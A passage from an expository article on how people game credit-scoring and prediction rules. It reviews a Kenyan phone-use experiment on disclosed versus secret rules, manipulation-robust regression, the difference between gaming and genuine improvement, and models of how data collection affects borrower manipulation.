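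The individual estimates are uncertain. Each cent paid per text raised the number of texts by an estimated 24.5, with a standard error of 16.1, although the payments taken together clearly changed behaviour. Some estimates of *c* run into the billions, which only means that participants hardly reacted. The experiment can't show whether people were unable to change a behaviour or didn't think it worth changing.

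The estimation procedure also pushes uncertain costs upwards to avoid fitting noise. This could invalidate a security guarantee of the kind that Kireev and colleagues describe, which holds only if the assumed costs are no higher than the real ones.

One action could also change several fields. Paying people for missed incoming calls led them to send more texts, perhaps to ask friends to call them. The data were too noisy to measure most of these side effects, so the researchers set them all to zero.

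### A rule that expects a response

The standard rule came from LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. The researchers limited each rule to three behaviours so that participants could understand it. LASSO chooses weights that fit people's natural behaviour, while the strategy-robust rule chooses the intercept *α* and weights *β* that fit their behaviour after they have responded. With one behaviour, it minimises the average of

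$$\left[\,y - \alpha - \beta\left(x + \frac{\beta}{c}\right)\right]^2$$

where *y* is the payment the person should receive. A larger weight uses more of the information in a behaviour but also gives people more reason to change it. The two rules for income, in cents per action, come from Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, a later version of the study.

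| Behaviour | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0 | −0.121 |

The robust rule puts 13% less weight on calls and 73% less on texts sent, which are far easier to change. Under the standard rule, the cost formula predicts that a typical participant would send 0.395/0.035, or about 11, fewer texts a week, which would earn her only 4.5 cents. If everyone did the same, the researchers could undo the effect by subtracting 4.5 cents from every payment. The damage comes from differences between people. If some cut 5 texts and others cut 50, the rule can no longer identify who naturally sends few.

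Many companies instead wait for people to respond to a model and then retrain it. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this approach with an invented population in which half the people could change their behaviour ten times as easily as the rest.

| Rule | Squared error on its training data | Squared error once people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | 1.90 | 1,491 |
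| Retrained twice | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Robust | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The retrained rules were still alternating after 1,000 rounds. The researchers picked an extreme case, so the sizes of the effects can't be used to estimate a real lender's losses. But a lender that checked each new model only against the latest data would have seen a small error every time.

### What happened when people saw the rule

The 2025 version combines the results for all the characteristics the app was meant to predict. The table gives the typical error in the weekly payment (the root mean squared error).

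| Condition | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no reason to change | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Participants did not see the rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants saw the rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Forecast for participants who saw the rule | $7.78 | $4.02 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule's error was 9.3% above the secret standard rule's, so a lender disclosing its rule would lose much less accuracy if it also switched to the robust one. In the control weeks, which resemble the historical data lenders use to compare models, the standard rule had looked slightly better.

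The evidence is weaker for single characteristics. For income, the errors after disclosure were $3.68 and $3.48, each with a standard error of about $0.20. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income. A flat payment to everyone would have had an error of roughly $3.60, so the standard rule for income may have been no more accurate than a flat payment once people knew the rule.

The forecast for the standard rule was far too high. Participants exploited it much less than the cost estimates implied, perhaps because large changes are harder than the formula assumes. The cap of 1,000 shillings also limited how wrong a payment could be. The forecast for the robust rule was nearly right, probably because its smaller weights left less to exploit. The estimated costs were therefore good enough to design a better rule but not to predict the damage to the standard one. The same may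 apply to studies that calculate an attacker's profit from an assumed price list.

Participants who knew the target but not the scoring rule often guessed wrong about how to reach it. When the app offered money for looking like a high earner, they tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. Across all the complex challenges, 38.5% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when the rule was secret, compared with 75.4% when participants could see it. An optimiser with access to the model's score would seldom go in the wrong direction.

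A lender that can't run such an experiment could ask people how hard each change would be. Björkegren and colleagues tried this with hypothetical questions. The answers implied that calls were only 1.4 times as hard to change as texts, compared with about 14 times in the experiment. In forecasts, a rule based on the survey still achieved about four fifths of the experiment-based rule's improvement for income, but none of it for intelligence. Nobody tested the survey-based rules on real participants, and the forecasts rely on the same formula for how hard behavior is to change, which led to an overestimate of the damage to the standard rule.

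### How far phone use stands in for loan fields

The experiment most closely resembles lending in which the lender scores phone use or account activity directly. The app recorded what people did, so participants had to actually send texts or make calls to change their scores. An applicant who inflates her income on a form only has to type a different number, but she risks being caught. The experiment had no penalty for gaming, so it can't show how much the fear of a payslip check deters people from inflating their income.

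Each extra call also raised the payment a little. A loan decision instead has a threshold, which gives people just below it a strong reason to act and everyone else almost none. The average weekly payment was close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya, about $4.80, but participants had a stronger incentive than honest borrowers because they didn't have to repay the money.

The most important difference is that sending fewer texts did not change anyone's income or intelligence, the outcomes being predicted, whereas some changes that loan applicants make also affect whether they repay.

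### Gaming and improvement

Gaming changes only the field, while improvement also changes the outcome that the field helps to predict. Björkegren and colleagues credit this distinction to Kleinberg and Raghavan and illustrate it with a student who studies for an exam, which raises both her grade and her knowledge.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 15% of income. An applicant earns $5,000 a month and pays $900 on her debts. To qualify, she can lie about her income or pay off enough credit-card debt to lower her monthly payments by $180.

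| | Now | False income | Debt paid down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported monthly income | $5,000 | $6,250 | $5,000 |
| Monthly debt payments | $900 | $900 | $720 |
| Reported ratio | 18% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| True ratio | 18% | 18% | 14.4% |
| Income left after debt payments | $4,100 | $4,100 | $4,280 |

Both changes produce a valid record with the same ratio, and both get her the loan. An adversarial test has only the first three rows of the table and no repayment history for either altered record, because nobody made those loans. If the test copies the outcome from her original record, it counts paying down the debt as an attack.

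Knowing who writes each field helps, but it isn't always enough to tell gaming from improvement. When an applicant's card debt falls, the credit bureau reports the change, so it is probably genuine. But if she paid off the card with money borrowed from her brother, the bureau's record is accurate and she still owes as much as before. According to Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, Miller, Milli and Hardt argue that distinguishing the two requires the full causal graph, a map of which fields affect repayment and which are only correlated with it. A lender could learn part of that map by helping a random group of borrowers pay down their cards and comparing their later repayments with everyone else's.

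Without such evidence, researchers have to assume an answer, and the assumption can determine the result. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez assume that anyone who reaches a better record becomes as likely to repay as the people who already had it. When they simulate applicants' responses on real lending data, explaining decisions increases the lender's gains. Björkegren and colleagues assume that a person's true type stays fixed, and in their experiment disclosure makes predictions worse.

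Both could be right about different fields. If the lender checks no incomes, the applicant above will probably lie, because that costs less than paying down the card. If it checks every income, paying down the card may be the only way left to get the loan. Verification can therefore lead applicants to improve their finances instead of gaming the rule, as well as catch lies.

### What borrowers are known to have done

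Measuring misreporting requires a second source for the same fact, so direct evidence is hard to get. Björkegren and colleagues cite a case from Indonesia in which officials added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. People then under-reported their televisions by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer. They were hoping for benefits, not loans, but they too misreported a field they thought somebody would use.

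Björkegren and colleagues quote a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who altered his phone profile to get loans from a digital lender in Africa. He used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out which patterns of use won approval, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. The lender had kept its rule secret, and most of its customers may have guessed wrong about it, as the participants in Nairobi did, but one patient person still learned enough to exploit it.

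Evidence from US mortgages is less direct. Rajan and Xiong (2024), in *Data Regulation in Credit Markets*, cite earlier research finding that interest rates became worse at predicting which borrowers would default during the subprime boom, when lenders sold more and more of their loans to investors. They suggest manipulation as one possible explanation. Another is that lenders took less care over loans they meant to sell.

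None of these cases compares the income stated on a loan application with the applicant's verified income. A lender could make this comparison by checking payslips or tax records for a random sample of approved applicants, and could then track their repayments. LendingClub's column for verified income is no substitute if the company chose which applicants to check, because those applicants may already have differed from the ones it didn't check.

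### Why more data can invite more manipulation

Rajan and Xiong also model how manipulation depends on the amount of data a lender collects. In their model, borrowers know whether they are good or bad risks and can pay to disguise their digital profiles, for example by applying from an iPhone instead of an Android phone.

As a simplified example of the mechanism, suppose half of all borrowers repay 90% of the time, the other half repay 60% of the time, and the lender charges just enough interest to break even.

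| How often the data identify the borrower's type | Interest with a good profile | Interest with a bad profile | Reward for faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 33% | 33% | 0 points |
| 75% | 21% | 48% | 27 points |
| 100% | 11% | 67% | 56 points |

Better data make a good profile more valuable, so risky borrowers have more reason to fake one. If a third of them succeed despite the perfect data, borrowers with good profiles repay 82.5% of the time, exactly the rate the 75% data would give with no faking. In Rajan and Xiong's model, a lender may therefore choose to collect less data even when more would cost nothing.

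This result holds only if borrowers can see how much data the lender collects. Otherwise, the lender always gains by secretly collecting more. Borrowers in the model expect this and manipulate accordingly, so a disclosure law can help the lender by making its limits on data collection believable.

Disclosure made predictions worse in the Kenya experiment, which seems to point the other way, but the two studies disclose different things. Rajan and Xiong's borrowers learn how much data the lender uses, while the participants in Nairobi learned what each text and call was worth. Without disclosure, the model's borrowers correctly anticipate what the lender will do, but most of the changes the Nairobi participants made went in the wrong direction. As long as the rule stays secret, a lender loses less from secrecy if its customers guess badly.

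### The effort that honest applicants face

The smallest change that would get an application approved measures both how well a model resists manipulation and how much a refused applicant has to do to qualify. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, call the latter the applicant's effort and compare it between groups. If two similar applicants are refused, and one needs another $200 of income to qualify while the other needs $400, the second faces twice the effort.

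On mortgage data, refused women needed more effort than refused men to get approved, even when the model met standard fairness criteria, which cover only the decisions. Fang and colleagues then trained models with a penalty on this gap. When they treated each field as separate, the gap fell by more than half with little change in predictive performance. When they also counted knock-on effects, such as a higher income lowering the debt ratio, the gap fell by more than 90%, but predictive performance fell more and expected losses rose.

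These efforts are calculated from weights the researchers chose, and no applicant actually made the changes. The differences in ability seen in Nairobi suggest that two people at the same calculated distance could need quite different amounts of effort.

Defences such as the cost-aware trees of Chen and colleagues make approval harder to reach, and this may include honest applicants, like the one at 600 points. A lender can avoid some of this added difficulty by choosing fields that reliable borrowers can change more easily than unreliable ones. Björkegren and colleagues show in simulations that manipulation can then improve predictions, because the people who respond are the ones the lender wants. Regular saving may be such a field, since putting aside $50 a month is easier for someone with money to spare. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people named the hope of a larger loan among their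 top five reasons for saving in digital accounts. To test this, a lender would have to check whether customers who began saving to get a larger loan repay better than those who did not save.
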